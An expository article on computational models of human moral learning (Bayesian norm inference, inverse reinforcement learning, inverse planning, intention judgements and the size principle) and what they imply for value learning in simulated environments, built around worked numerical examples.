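# Computational models of human moral learning and what they imply for value learning in simulated environments

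## How a learner infers values from behaviour

Computational models of moral learning are mathematical accounts of how people learn what others want and what a community allows. Cognitive scientists usually treat this learning as statistical inference, in which the learner starts with candidate explanations, watches what people do, and shifts belief towards the explanations that best predicted it. Researchers in artificial intelligence use much the same mathematics for value learning, inferring what people want or consider right from their behaviour, judgements or reactions so that an artificial agent can act on it. They mostly test it in simulated environments, often grids of cells, where the designer has fully specified the states, actions and outcomes.

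A learner who watches other people has to work out whether their behaviour reflects their own goals and preferences or a norm, which is a rule, shared by a group, that classifies behaviour as permitted or not. Suppose a newcomer to an office building sees two people, one after the other, walk around an empty patch of the lobby floor. Their routes may just have happened to bend there, or there may be a norm against stepping on that patch. Tan and Ong (2019) begin *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* with a similar puzzle. Someone in a cafeteria in an unfamiliar country carries a tray to the far end of the room to return it, and the observer has to work out whether that person likes returning trays or custom requires it.

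Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic. In its odds form, for the lobby:

odds of a rule after a detour = odds of a rule before it × (probability of the detour if there is a rule ÷ probability of the detour if there is none)

Suppose the newcomer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a rule against crossing the patch, or odds of 1:9. If the rule existed, nine people in ten would follow it. Without the rule, three in ten would still go round the patch because of where they are heading. A detour is therefore three times as likely with the rule as without it. The first detour the newcomer sees moves the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, and the second moves them to 9:9. The newcomer now thinks the rule has a 50 per cent chance of existing, and a third detour would raise that to 75 per cent.

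The hypothesis space is the set of candidates the learner can consider, here "rule" and "no rule". The prior is the probability of each candidate before the learner sees the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour if a given candidate were true. The likelihoods here, 0.9 and 0.3, come from a behavioural model, which is the learner's assumption about how a person's values produce actions.

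None of these numbers came from the two detours, and the answer depends a good deal on them. A newcomer who starts at odds of 1 to 99 ends at about 8 per cent instead of 50. If the second person was following the first, the second detour adds nothing and the probability stays at 25 per cent. The set of explanations the newcomer considers matters at least as much. Suppose a cleaner has just polished the patch and people are walking round it to spare her work. Suppose also that this explanation was as probable beforehand as the rule and predicts detours equally well. After two detours, each explanation has a probability of about 35 per cent, and no number of further detours will separate them. A newcomer who never thought of the polish would only grow more confident in the rule, reaching odds of 6,561 to 1 after ten detours, whether or not the patch had been polished.

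### From rewards to actions and back

Crossing a lobby takes several steps, and the worth of each depends on where it leads. The usual model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines by five components. The states are the possible situations, here the cell in which a person stands. The actions are the available moves, and the transition probabilities give the chance that a move from one state leads to another. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome and represents what the agent values. The discount factor, written γ and usually a little below 1, sets how much the future counts, so a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ to the power k. A policy is a way of choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

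Suppose the door is four steps straight ahead and worth 10, the patch covers only the second step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Walking straight is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, about 6.56. Going round takes six steps and is worth 10 × 0.9⁶, about 5.31, so someone who cares only about the door walks across the patch. If stepping on the patch carries a penalty c, the straight route is worth 6.56 − 0.81c, and the detour is better once c exceeds about 1.54.

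Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses that calculation by inferring reward from behaviour. Given the states, the actions, usually the transitions and the discount factor, and a record of what somebody did, it returns a reward function that would account for the record. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and derives three algorithms for choosing among them. The set is large. In the lobby, for example, a penalty of 2 and a penalty of 200 produce exactly the same detour. Theorists call this problem partial identifiability.

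*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) assigns a probability to every reward function instead of choosing one. It combines the observed behaviour with a prior over rewards and a likelihood. The prior is flat if the learner knows nothing, concentrated near zero if most states probably do not matter, or peaked at both extremes if a few states are goals and the rest are not. The likelihood makes an action's probability rise exponentially with its long-run value (Boltzmann rationality). The result is a posterior, which is the prior revised by the evidence.

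A learner can act on a posterior without deciding which reward is true. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that is optimal for the average reward under the posterior has the smallest expected loss. Suppose that breaking the lobby's rule, if there is one, carries a penalty of 4. If the two walkers chose their routes independently, the probability of a rule is 50 per cent and the average penalty is 2. That is above the threshold of 1.54, so the newcomer should go round. If the second walker was only following the first, the probability is 25 per cent and the average penalty is 1, so the newcomer should walk straight across.

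Inferring a reward helps a learner in situations where it has no behaviour to copy. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that learns to drive across a city from an expert's routes. If the robot only copies turns, it has no guidance at a junction the expert never visited, but it can plan a route there if it has learned that the expert prefers faster roads and fewer stop signs. Similarly, if the newcomer in the lobby only copies the detour, it becomes useless once somebody moves the door.

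### Goals, regard for others, and norms

A detour can carry information about three different things, and each would lead the newcomer to expect something different tomorrow.

The narrowest thing a learner can infer from behaviour is one person's goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, modelled how people infer goals from actions. In their model, the observer asks which goal would have led a planner to do what this person did. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a goal is a reward located in one or a few states, such as the lift on the far side of a lobby. An observer who knows the goal can predict where this person will walk next, but hardly anything about what other people will do.

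A walker may also go round the patch to spare the cleaner's work, which means giving some weight to her welfare. A simple model adds w times the cleaner's reward to the walker's own, where a positive w represents consideration, zero represents indifference and a negative w represents spite. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, modelled a judgement of this kind, whether one agent is helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box. This is harder than inferring a goal, because the observer needs some idea of what the second agent wants before they can recognise the first agent's behaviour as help. The newcomer learns something about the walker that applies beyond this situation, since a considerate walker will probably be considerate elsewhere and cross the patch once the polish is dry.

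Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, treat norms as shared by a group and reserve the reward function for each agent's individual desires. They define a norm as a function that takes the history of what an agent has done and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. Their learner looks for "apparent violations of self-interest", in which people take on a burden, such as two extra steps, that their individual desires don't explain. Each agent also assigns a penalty to breaking a norm it believes in, so norms enter its planning much as the penalty c did.

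A private dislike of the patch and a norm against stepping on it can look identical in one walker's behaviour. Observing several walkers helps to separate them, because the walkers share a norm but may have different desires. Tan and Ong build their model on this difference, using observations of different people as evidence about the same norm while treating each person's desires separately. The shared norm is also why the newcomer could multiply the evidence from the two detours. That step is reliable only to the extent that the walkers belong to one group with one set of rules. Two visitors from another office who were following their own habit would mislead a newcomer who pooled their detours with everybody else's.

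### Four senses of scaling

Whether value learning works beyond small worlds is several questions at once, and the evidence on them points in different directions.

Increasing the *size* of a problem adds both states and hypotheses. Gammelli and colleagues explain that with n state variables that can each take M values, an exact planner has to evaluate M to the power n states at every stage. If each variable has ten values, two variables make a hundred states and ten make ten billion. The number of hypotheses grows in a similar way. Twenty candidate norms, each of which may or may not hold, give more than a million possible sets of norms, so Oldenburg and Tan use an approximation.

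Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random problems of 10 to 1,000 states. Bayesian methods stayed near that range for years, largely because they had to solve a planning problem repeatedly for different candidate rewards. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by first inferring the long-run values of actions and then working back to the rewards. Their method is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. Given 20 demonstrations of each video game, it scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for a strong method that yields no posterior. This is real progress on problem size, but the demonstrator was a program that chose its moves in the Boltzmann-rational way the method assumes, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with a human player.

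*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could learn unfamiliar norms and still follow them when the same world was rearranged. The models were newcomers in simulated cafés, shops and similar places, each with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, where anyone who broke the norm received a visible mark. After 200 steps of taking part, the best model, Claude Opus 5, finished its task without a violation in 55.3 per cent of test episodes in the layout where it had learned, and in 51.3 per cent in layouts it had not seen. Rearranging the room therefore made little difference, and inferring the norm was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0 per cent of episodes when it had to infer the norm and 90.7 per cent when the experimenters told it the norm.

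*Real people* means human beings rather than simulated ones. The other inhabitants of NormGym follow scripts, which Li and colleagues list as one of its limitations. Unlike people in a lobby, these inhabitants behave consistently with the script's assumptions.

IRL can work at large scale with data from real people. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) inferred route preferences from real travellers' trips on a road network of 200 million states. They split the map by region, compressed the graph and used a planner that needed less computation for the distant part of each route. Their worldwide model's preferred driving route matched the traveller's exactly in 49.6 per cent of cases, against 42.8 per cent for a hand-designed scoring rule.

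However, the problem suited the method unusually well. The map and the destination of every trip were known, and the engineers could list in advance the properties of a road that a driver might care about. The model had to learn which kinds of road drivers favoured, but not whether they avoided a street from personal preference or because the neighbourhood disapproves of through traffic. The trips came from people using the app's navigation mode, so the app's suggestions may have influenced some of their routes.

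The Google Maps model also learned from an enormous number of trips, while the newcomer saw only two detours. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes this as a general difference between engineering and cognitive science. Engineers tend to fit loosely structured models to large sets of expert behaviour, whereas cognitive scientists try to explain how people infer so much from a few observations by crediting them with structured hypotheses and a great deal of background knowledge. In the lobby, that knowledge consisted of a short list of candidates, a prior, a guess at how reliably people follow rules, and a belief that the two walkers acted independently. The question is which of these assumptions the inference depends on in models of human learners, and whether they still hold outside the small world where a designer made them true.

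## Inferring goals and intentions from actions

If the newcomer in the lobby knew where somebody was going, predicting their route would be an ordinary planning problem. Inverse planning solves that problem once for each place the person might be going, and then compares the predictions with what the person did. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the candidate goals and give each a prior probability.
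2. For each goal, work out the long-run value of every available action to someone who has that goal. Theorists write this value as Q.
3. Turn the values into the probability that such a person would take each action.
4. Multiply each goal's probability by the probability it gave to the action the person took, rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and repeat for the next action.

Turning values into probabilities requires an assumption about how reliably people pick the best action. If the observer assumes that they always do, a single wasted step rules out the true goal for good. Boltzmann rationality, which Ramachandran and Amir also built into their learner, is more forgiving:

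probability of an action, given a goal = exp(β × Q of that action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

When β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. For any β in between, serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones.

Suppose a corridor forks, with the lift to the left and the stairs to the right. Turning towards the one a person wants is worth 2 more to them than turning the other way. With β at 1, the person turns towards their goal with probability 0.88. An observer who starts out thinking the two goals equally likely therefore gives the lift a probability of 0.88 after one left turn, and 0.98 after another at a similar fork. With β at 0.5 the figures are 0.73 and 0.88, so an observer who thinks people are half as reliable needs twice as many turns to reach the same confidence.

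The formula contains β and Q only as a product, so halving β has the same effect as halving the difference in value between the turns. An observer who sees only the turns can't tell a careless person who badly wants the lift from a careful person who only slightly prefers it. Modellers usually avoid this problem by setting the penalties themselves (1 for every step, say) and then choosing the β that fits best.

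### How well inverse planning predicts human judgements

Baker and colleagues tested this account with short animations of a dot crossing a grid 17 cells wide and 9 high, with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. Participants learned that the dot was an intelligent alien on its way to one of the goals. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations that stopped partway, and rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another 16 watched longer walks and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier moment. In a third, 23 people watched an alien walk to the same place up to four times and predicted its path from a new starting point.

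The researchers compared three planning models, each allowing a different kind of goal, with a simple rule that picks the goal the alien last moved towards. The table shows how closely each one's predictions correlated with people's average ratings, on judgements the researchers had not used to fit it. A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions and ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

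| Model | Judging a walk in progress | Looking back | Predicting a new walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the rule of thumb matched people's judgments almost as well as the best planner did, because the two make similar predictions for most walks. Their predictions differed when an alien walked round the wall although the wall had a gap. Its last few steps fitted goals A and B equally well, but an alien going to B would have saved time by using the gap. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The planning models also gave A a higher probability, while the rule of thumb gave the two goals nearly equal probabilities. If the alien then turned towards B, people switched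 to B at once. The model with one fixed goal still gave A the higher probability, because all the earlier steps were evidence against B.

In the third experiment, people predicted an indirect path if they had seen the alien go well out of its way through the same empty cell, and they grew more confident when it did so from several starting points. Only the model with intermediate stops could reproduce this pattern. The model with a changeable goal accounted for each detour as a change of goal, and so predicted more changes. Baker and colleagues also calculated which kind of goal best explained all the walks in each experiment, and it was always the kind that best matched people's judgements. Participants may therefore have inferred from the walks what kind of goal to expect.

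The best model's β was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Even within the first experiment, the model that assumed one fixed goal needed a β of 0.5, because it could explain a detour only as a mistake. A low β can therefore mean that the observer's list of possible goals is too short, rather than that the walker is careless.

All these results are about how people interpret others' actions. Because the experimenters designed the walks, the close fit shows that people expect others to move efficiently, not whether they do. A machine that learns values from human behaviour depends on how people actually act.

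### Goals that involve somebody else

An observer can infer how much weight someone gives to another person's welfare in the same way. Suppose a woman reaches the lift first and can hold the door for a colleague. Holding it lowers her utility by 1, and catching the lift raises his by 3. If she gives his welfare the same weight as her own, holding the door is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to her. If she is indifferent to him, it is worth −1, and if she wishes him ill, with a weight of −1, it is worth −4. With β at 1, the probabilities that she holds the door are 0.88, 0.27 and 0.02 respectively. An observer who gave the three attitudes equal priors and sees her hold the door gives goodwill a probability of 0.75, indifference 0.23 and ill will 0.02.

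All this assumes that he wants the lift. If he is heading for the stairs, holding the door lowers her utility by 1 and does nothing for him, whatever her attitude toward him. The probability of each attitude therefore stays at one third.

Ullman and colleagues tested a model of this form on 20 adults, who watched a small agent and a large one move around a maze containing a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. The large agent could push the small one, move the boulder or block a passage. Participants chose whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping the small agent or was hindering it. The rival model predicted people's answers from ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and how it was changing, without modeling the agents' planning.

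The planning model and the cue model had similar overall correlations, at 0.83 and 0.77. The cue model was slightly better at identifying when an agent wanted the flower or the tree, but much worse at distinguishing help from hindrance, where its correlation was 0.44 against the planning model's 0.73. It also transferred badly, with a correlation of only 0.42 when the researchers fitted it to scenes without a boulder and tested it on scenes with one, and 0.36 in the other direction. The planning model has an advantage when the layout changes because it defines help by its effect on the other agent's reward. Pushing an agent along, clearing its path and stepping aside can therefore all count as help without anyone having to list them.

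People's judgments differed from the planning model's in a scene where the small agent had almost reached the flower when the large one came over, pushed the small one and left. People saw this as help. The model did not count the push as evidence of helpfulness, because a helper could have stayed put and saved itself the effort.

An efficient helper can also look indifferent. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, used the same model to animate a helpful robot and a walking cube of cheese. The cheese reached its goal unaided, so the robot went about its own business and moved just as an indifferent robot would. The researchers then chose movements for their effect on an inverse planner. In one of their studies, this made viewers nine times as likely to identify the characters' relationship correctly. People who know they are being watched can also choose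 actions for their effect on the observer, and an observer who assumes that they are simply pursuing their goals will misread those actions.

### Means and side effects

Moral judgement often depends on whether a person intended a particular harm, and knowing the person's goal is not enough to tell. In the standard example, someone throws a switch that diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, count an outcome as intended if the person's plan depends on it. To test this, they diagram the person's choices, their effects and how much the person values each effect, and find the best plan. Then they delete an effect and see whether the best plan changes.

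If each life counts as 1, throwing the switch saves five people and kills one, so it is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Throwing it would still be the best choice if no one died, so the death is a side effect. If it didn't save the five, it would be worth −1 and the person would leave the switch alone, so the rescue is intended.

In a variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on that track. Without the collision there would be no reason to throw the switch, so the model classifies the collision as intended. The man's death is still a side effect, because the plan would also work if he survived. Earlier experiments found that people think it less permissible to throw the switch on the loop than on the ordinary side track, even though one person dies and five are saved in both cases.

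The test applies to whole plans as well as single actions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a case with one person on the main track and five on the side track. A second switch leads from the side track to an empty siding. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, but if whoever throws it also intends to throw the second, the first throw is part of a plan that kills nobody.

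Observers rarely know how much someone values each life, so the model infers desires, norms and intentions together. It samples combinations of desires and norms from a prior, finds the best plan for each, and keeps the combinations that would have produced the observed action. Participants judged it highly impermissible to divert the trolley from one stranger towards two, and inferred that the person who diverted it intended the deaths. When the single stranger was replaced by that person's brother, they judged the same action permissible. They could then explain it by a norm of valuing loved ones more, without supposing that the person wanted anyone dead.

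The researchers also wrote formulas that turn these inferences into predictions of how permissible people will find an action. The first depends only on the probability that the person intended harm. Permissibility falls from 0.80 when that probability is 10 per cent to 0.20 when it is 50 per cent. The second depends only on lives saved minus lives lost, and gives a permissibility of 0.77 when an action saves five people and kills one. Since that figure is the same for the side track and the loop, counting lives cannot explain why people judge them differently. The full model takes a weighted average of the two formulas.

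The distinction between means and side effects affects a learner's prediction of what somebody will do next. A person who accepted a death as a side effect would welcome a route that avoided it, while a person who wanted the death would not. But the deletion test is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. An observer who did not know that the track looped back would mistake the collision for a side effect.

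### Goals behind failed plans

Boltzmann rationality assumes that people know exactly what every action is worth and err only by sometimes choosing a poor one anyway. People who lock themselves out of the house make a different kind of mistake, because they take each step deliberately but don't think far enough ahead.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person as a planner who searches a limited and variable number of possible situations, heads for a promising one, and plans again when the partial plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As new actions come in, the observer extends these plans and gives more weight to the guesses that match the actions.

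The researchers tested this on a maze puzzle with coloured gems behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so a player who wastes one can permanently lose access to a gem. Eight people judged the player's goal in ten runs, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The limited planner's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with Boltzmann rationality. In one run, the player turned back to fetch a key needed for the blue gem. Both people and the limited planner then judged blue more likely to be the goal. The Boltzmann learner still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because it treats undoing one's last few steps as a fairly likely accident. This was only a pilot study, but the larger experiments that followed support the same conclusion.

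Assuming limited planning also reduces the observer's computation, since it no longer has to find the best action in every state for every goal. In a simulated computer-security problem with 20 goals and about 10³⁰ states, the method ranked the correct goal first in 87 per cent of cases after seeing three quarters of the actions. Ordinary Bayesian IRL could not evaluate enough of the states and scored 5 per cent, which is no better than guessing. In a taxi problem with only 125 states, Bayesian IRL did better, with 92 per cent against 67 per cent for the limited-planning method.

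These gains concern problem size, and the comparison used simulated agents that either planned optimally or used the planner that the method assumes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recorded five people solving puzzles. The method identified their goals in 79 per cent of runs through the maze and 73 per cent of runs of a block-stacking puzzle, compared with 73 and 87 per cent for simulated agents that fitted its assumptions exactly. The people's goals were therefore no harder to identify in the maze, but noticeably harder in the block-stacking puzzle.

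*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two further kinds of mistake: slips in carrying out a plan and confusion about the goal itself. In the maze, where the goals were too simple to confuse, the full model's correlation with human judgements was 0.87 (18 participants). In the block puzzle, where players stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, it was 0.86 (27 participants).

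In one maze run, the player used a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and then could not open the second. People recognised red as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they knew that the player would never reach it. The Boltzmann learner lowered the probability of red and raised that of yellow, the only gem the player could still reach. An assistant that relied on this learner might have helped the player reach the wrong gem. In the block puzzle, people who saw a player stack the letters P, A, E, R guessed "pear", while the Boltzmann learner assigned a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to spell from there.

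Alanqary and colleagues removed each kind of mistake from their model in turn to see what it contributed. In the maze, the model without limited planning did much worse when players had failed to think ahead, and the model without slips did much worse when they had taken a false step. In the block puzzle, the model without goal confusion did worse on misspellings. However, the Boltzmann learner explained false steps in the maze slightly better than the full model. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the block puzzle, probably because players corrected them within a move or two, so they looked like slips. Its best-fitting β was 0.125 in the maze and 2 in the block puzzle, although each action cost 1 in both, so a value measured in one puzzle would have been wrong by a factor of 16 in the other.

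People seem able to infer someone's goal despite a mistake, without identifying what kind of mistake it was. In the block puzzle, they correctly identified slips only 20 per cent of the time.

### Relationships as a source of costs

In the maze models, moving costs effort and nothing else. Among people, an action can be easy and still be awkward. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added this second kind of cost. Two people who buy a burrito can take bites from it in turn, fetch a knife and divide it, or go without. The model treats the pair as a single planner and gives each option the value

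desire × how far the option satisfies it − effort − risk × (1 − intimacy)ᵏ

where each term also has a weight that the researchers fitted to the data. Risk measures how far an action exposes the two people to each other, here through saliva. Intimacy runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the closest, and k is another fitted number.

Suppose that eating adds 2 to the value of an action, fetching a knife subtracts 1, the weighted risk of biting from the same burrito is 3, and β and k are both 1. Taking bites in turn is then worth 1.7 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9 and −0.7 for two colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1. The couple share bites with probability 0.60 and the colleagues with probability 0.12. An observer who first thinks the two relationships equally likely and then sees the pair share bites gives the closer one a probability of 0.83. If the nearest knife is at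 another food truck and fetching it subtracts 3, that probability is only 0.75, because even colleagues then have some reason to share bites instead of getting the knife.

Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 adults in the United States. Participants read short stories and gave their opinions before and after learning what the two characters did. The researchers then compared the change in opinions with the model's prediction.

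In two of the experiments, participants knew the characters' relationship and judged how much they wanted the food. Sharing was stronger evidence that the characters wanted the food when they were on formal terms, because they had more awkwardness to overcome, while declining to share was stronger evidence of indifference to the food when they were close. In another two, participants knew how much the characters wanted the food and judged their relationship. Sharing bites suggested closeness, but less so when the characters were very keen on the food or a knife was hard to get. The last two experiments replaced food with other kinds of exposure, such as using the same chapstick, sleeping under one blanket or comparing salaries.

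The model's predictions correlated with people's changes of opinion at 0.991, 0.987 and 0.988 in the three pairs of experiments. Because of random variation in the ratings, even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.997. When the researchers applied the weights from the food stories to the other stories, the correlation was still 0.977. These are correlations between averages over 16 stories and many participants, so they are weak evidence of how well the model predicts one person's reading of one story. Chen and colleagues also adjusted the model after looking at its errors, so that alternatives relevant to the question could count for more. They report the preregistered version separately.

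They compared the full model with one that lacked the social cost and one that had only the social cost. A model with no variable for intimacy cannot infer it, so a simpler model's failures are informative only where it could have succeeded. The model without the social cost inferred nearly the same level of desire whatever the relationship. The model with only the social cost correctly inferred closeness from shared bites but did not account for hunger or for the knife being far away.

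The study also extends inverse planning from grid mazes to stories. In a maze, the rules determine which actions are available, but a story leaves most of the alternatives unstated. The researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, propose the alternatives, usually two to four, and score each for satisfaction, effort and risk. The planning model then used those scores. This makes open-ended situations manageable, but it also introduces the language model's assumptions about what is normal. The researchers prompted it to answer as a regular adult from the United States and did not compare its alternatives or scores with ones given by people.

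The rule that intimacy makes exposure less uncomfortable was built into the model, so the study does not show how people learn it. Which actions count as risky also varies by culture. In some cultures, acquaintances routinely eat from one dish, kiss on the cheek or tell each other what they earn. The model also treats the pair as one planner, so it cannot represent a person who goes along reluctantly, and reluctance matters a great deal for moral judgement.

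### What the observer has to know beforehand

Baker and colleagues gave their models the penalty for each move and the rules for how actions change the alien's position, and assumed that participants already knew both. They told participants that the alien was an intelligent being with a goal. Later models relax some of these assumptions, but each still starts with a map or description of the situation, a set of candidate explanations, and assumed penalties for actions.

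Suppose the way to the stairs is closed at the fork in the corridor. A person can then only turn left, so the turn is equally probable under both goals. An observer who knows about the closure therefore keeps the probability that the person is going to the lift at 0.50. An observer whose map doesn't show the closure raises it to 0.88 after one turn and becomes more certain with every further turn of the same kind.

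Leaving a goal off the list can be just as damaging, which is why the correlation for the model with one fixed goal fell to −0.03. Adding goals only partly solves the problem because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a goal with enough intermediate stops can fit any path perfectly, including its accidental deviations. The prior therefore has to assign lower probability to complicated goals, so that a stop becomes credible only when the detour is large or keeps recurring.

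An observer who doesn't know how hard an option is can sometimes infer it, but becomes less certain about everything else. In four of their six experiments, Chen and colleagues left out how hard the less intimate option would be, and participants inferred it along with the relationship or the desire. With the burrito figures above, suppose the knife is equally likely to be close by or at another truck. Seeing the pair share bites then raises the probability of the closer relationship to 0.78, and the probability that the knife is at another truck from 0.50 to 0.60. The observer can infer both from one action only because they still know how much the pair wanted the burrito and what else the pair could have done.

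## Inferring how far a rule reaches from a few violations

An observer who has worked out what somebody intended may still not know whether the community allows it, or whom a rule against it covers. Most rules bind only some people. A rule against taking money out of the till, for example, covers customers but not cashiers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, give the anthropological example of the Mbuti, who thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from people in villages.

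Children have to learn a rule's limits from very little information. Parents correcting a young child mostly say "no" or "don't", and seldom say whom the rule covers or when it stops applying. Partington and colleagues conclude that any explanation has to show how children can learn these limits from one or a few examples, without anyone pointing out cases the rule doesn't cover. Similarly, children learn what "dog" means without hearing a list of everything that isn't a dog.

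### The size principle

Suppose 20 people work on one floor of the office building, 10 of them contractors and 10 employees, and all of them eat lunch at their desks. During the first week, the newcomer hears the office manager tell three people, all contractors, that this is against the rules. The three broke the rule whether it applies only to contractors or to everyone on the floor.

If the rule binds everyone, the manager could have picked any of 20 people, so each had a 1 in 20 chance of being the one she spoke to. If it binds only contractors, each contractor had a 1 in 10 chance. In general, if a hypothesis h covers |h| people and the manager picks at random from the people it covers, the probability that she picks a particular series of n people is

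likelihood = (1 ÷ |h|)ⁿ

as long as h covers all of them, and 0 if it doesn't. For the three contractors, this gives 1 in 1,000 under the narrow rule and 1 in 8,000 under the wide one. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1, and a fourth contractor would make it 16 to 1. This is the size principle: among hypotheses that fit the examples, the narrower one gains probability with each further example.

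If a rule were wide, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all the observed violations to be of one narrow kind. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, illustrate this with a die that comes up 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1. If the die had ten sides, it would be odd that no roll was above 4. Those eight rolls are about 1,500 times as likely with a four-sided die as with a ten-sided one.

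The result still depends on the prior. If the newcomer initially thinks a rule for everyone is four times as likely as a rule for contractors, then after the three violations the contractor rule is only twice as likely as the general one. If the manager then speaks to one employee, that eliminates the contractor rule, no matter how many contractors the manager spoke to before.

The formula also assumes that the manager picks her examples from the people the rule covers, which statisticians call strong sampling. In weak sampling, somebody chooses the examples without regard to the rule and labels them afterwards. Suppose the manager walks along a row of desks and tells each person whether they are breaking the rule. She would have reached the same three contractors whatever the rule was, and they would be violators under either version, so the newcomer's odds do not change until the manager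 reaches an employee.

The inference depends on the number of possible violations, not the number of people. If the employees always ate in the canteen, every violator would be a contractor even if the rule applied to everyone.

The manager may also be watching only contractors. Suppose the newcomer gives this a 50 per cent chance and otherwise expects her to treat everyone alike. The three violations then favour the narrow rule by only 1.8 to 1. Further violations of the same kind can never raise that ratio above 2 to 1, because selective enforcement explains them as well as the narrow rule does.

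### Doing and allowing

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) used the size principle to explain why people read many moral rules more narrowly than a utilitarian would. A utilitarian who dislikes open fire doors cares how many are open, not who opened them. Most people would take a rule about fire doors to forbid propping one open, but not walking past one that somebody else has propped. Psychologists had attributed such distinctions to emotional reactions or an innate moral grammar. Nichols and colleagues argued that children could learn them statistically, from scant and ambiguous evidence.

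The rule against propping doors open is the smaller hypothesis, because a rule against letting them stand open also covers anyone who walks past an open one. Suppose four people walk past for each one who props a door. Under the wide rule, only one violation in five is a case of propping. Each time a child hears someone told off for propping a door, the odds shift towards the narrow rule by a factor of 5. After three such examples and none of walking past, the total shift is a factor of 125.

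The same reasoning applies to intended harm and side effects, as the philosopher Joshua May explains in a review of Nichols's later book (May, *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, 2023). A pupil might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or set off the fire alarm knowing that it will make the classmate cry. A rule against making people cry on purpose covers only the first case, so it is narrower than a rule that covers both. But to learn the narrower rule, a child must infer which harms people intended, as in the model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues.

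In the 2016 experiments, participants inferred a rule against causing an outcome, but not against allowing it, from a single example of a person intentionally causing it. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report this result and suggest that participants already expected such a rule because most of the rules they had learned before were of that kind. The result therefore does not show how much the size principle contributed to the inference.

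### How adults and children respond to the evidence

Partington and colleagues tested the size principle more directly by varying the size of the violators' group. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants of two invented kinds, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. A video picked out four ribbon wearers, all from one group, with the words "This is against the rule." Participants then judged whether other inhabitants were breaking the rule, including ribbon wearers from the other group. Participants also repeated the task with hats.

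The group in the video made up 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the island's population, depending on the participant. The researchers compared people's answers with those of an unbiased Bayesian learner, which assigns equal prior probability to a rule for one group and a rule for everyone. If the group's share is s, the odds of the rule for everyone after four violations are s⁴ to 1.

| Share of the island in the video's group | Unbiased learner: probability of the wide rule | Adults who applied the rule to the other group |
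|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% |

Adults were more likely to infer a narrow rule when the violators came from a smaller group, as the size principle predicts. They also inferred wide rules much more often than the unbiased learner did, which Partington and colleagues interpret as a prior favouring inclusive rules.

That prior can't be the whole explanation, though. When there is only one group on the island, the four violations give no evidence about scope, so the 70 per cent in the last row suggests prior odds of about 7 to 3 for the wide rule. With those odds, the formula still predicts under 1 per cent for the 20 per cent group. Matching the observed 28 per cent would take prior odds of about 240 to 1. People's answers changed with the size of the group, but far less than the formula predicts.

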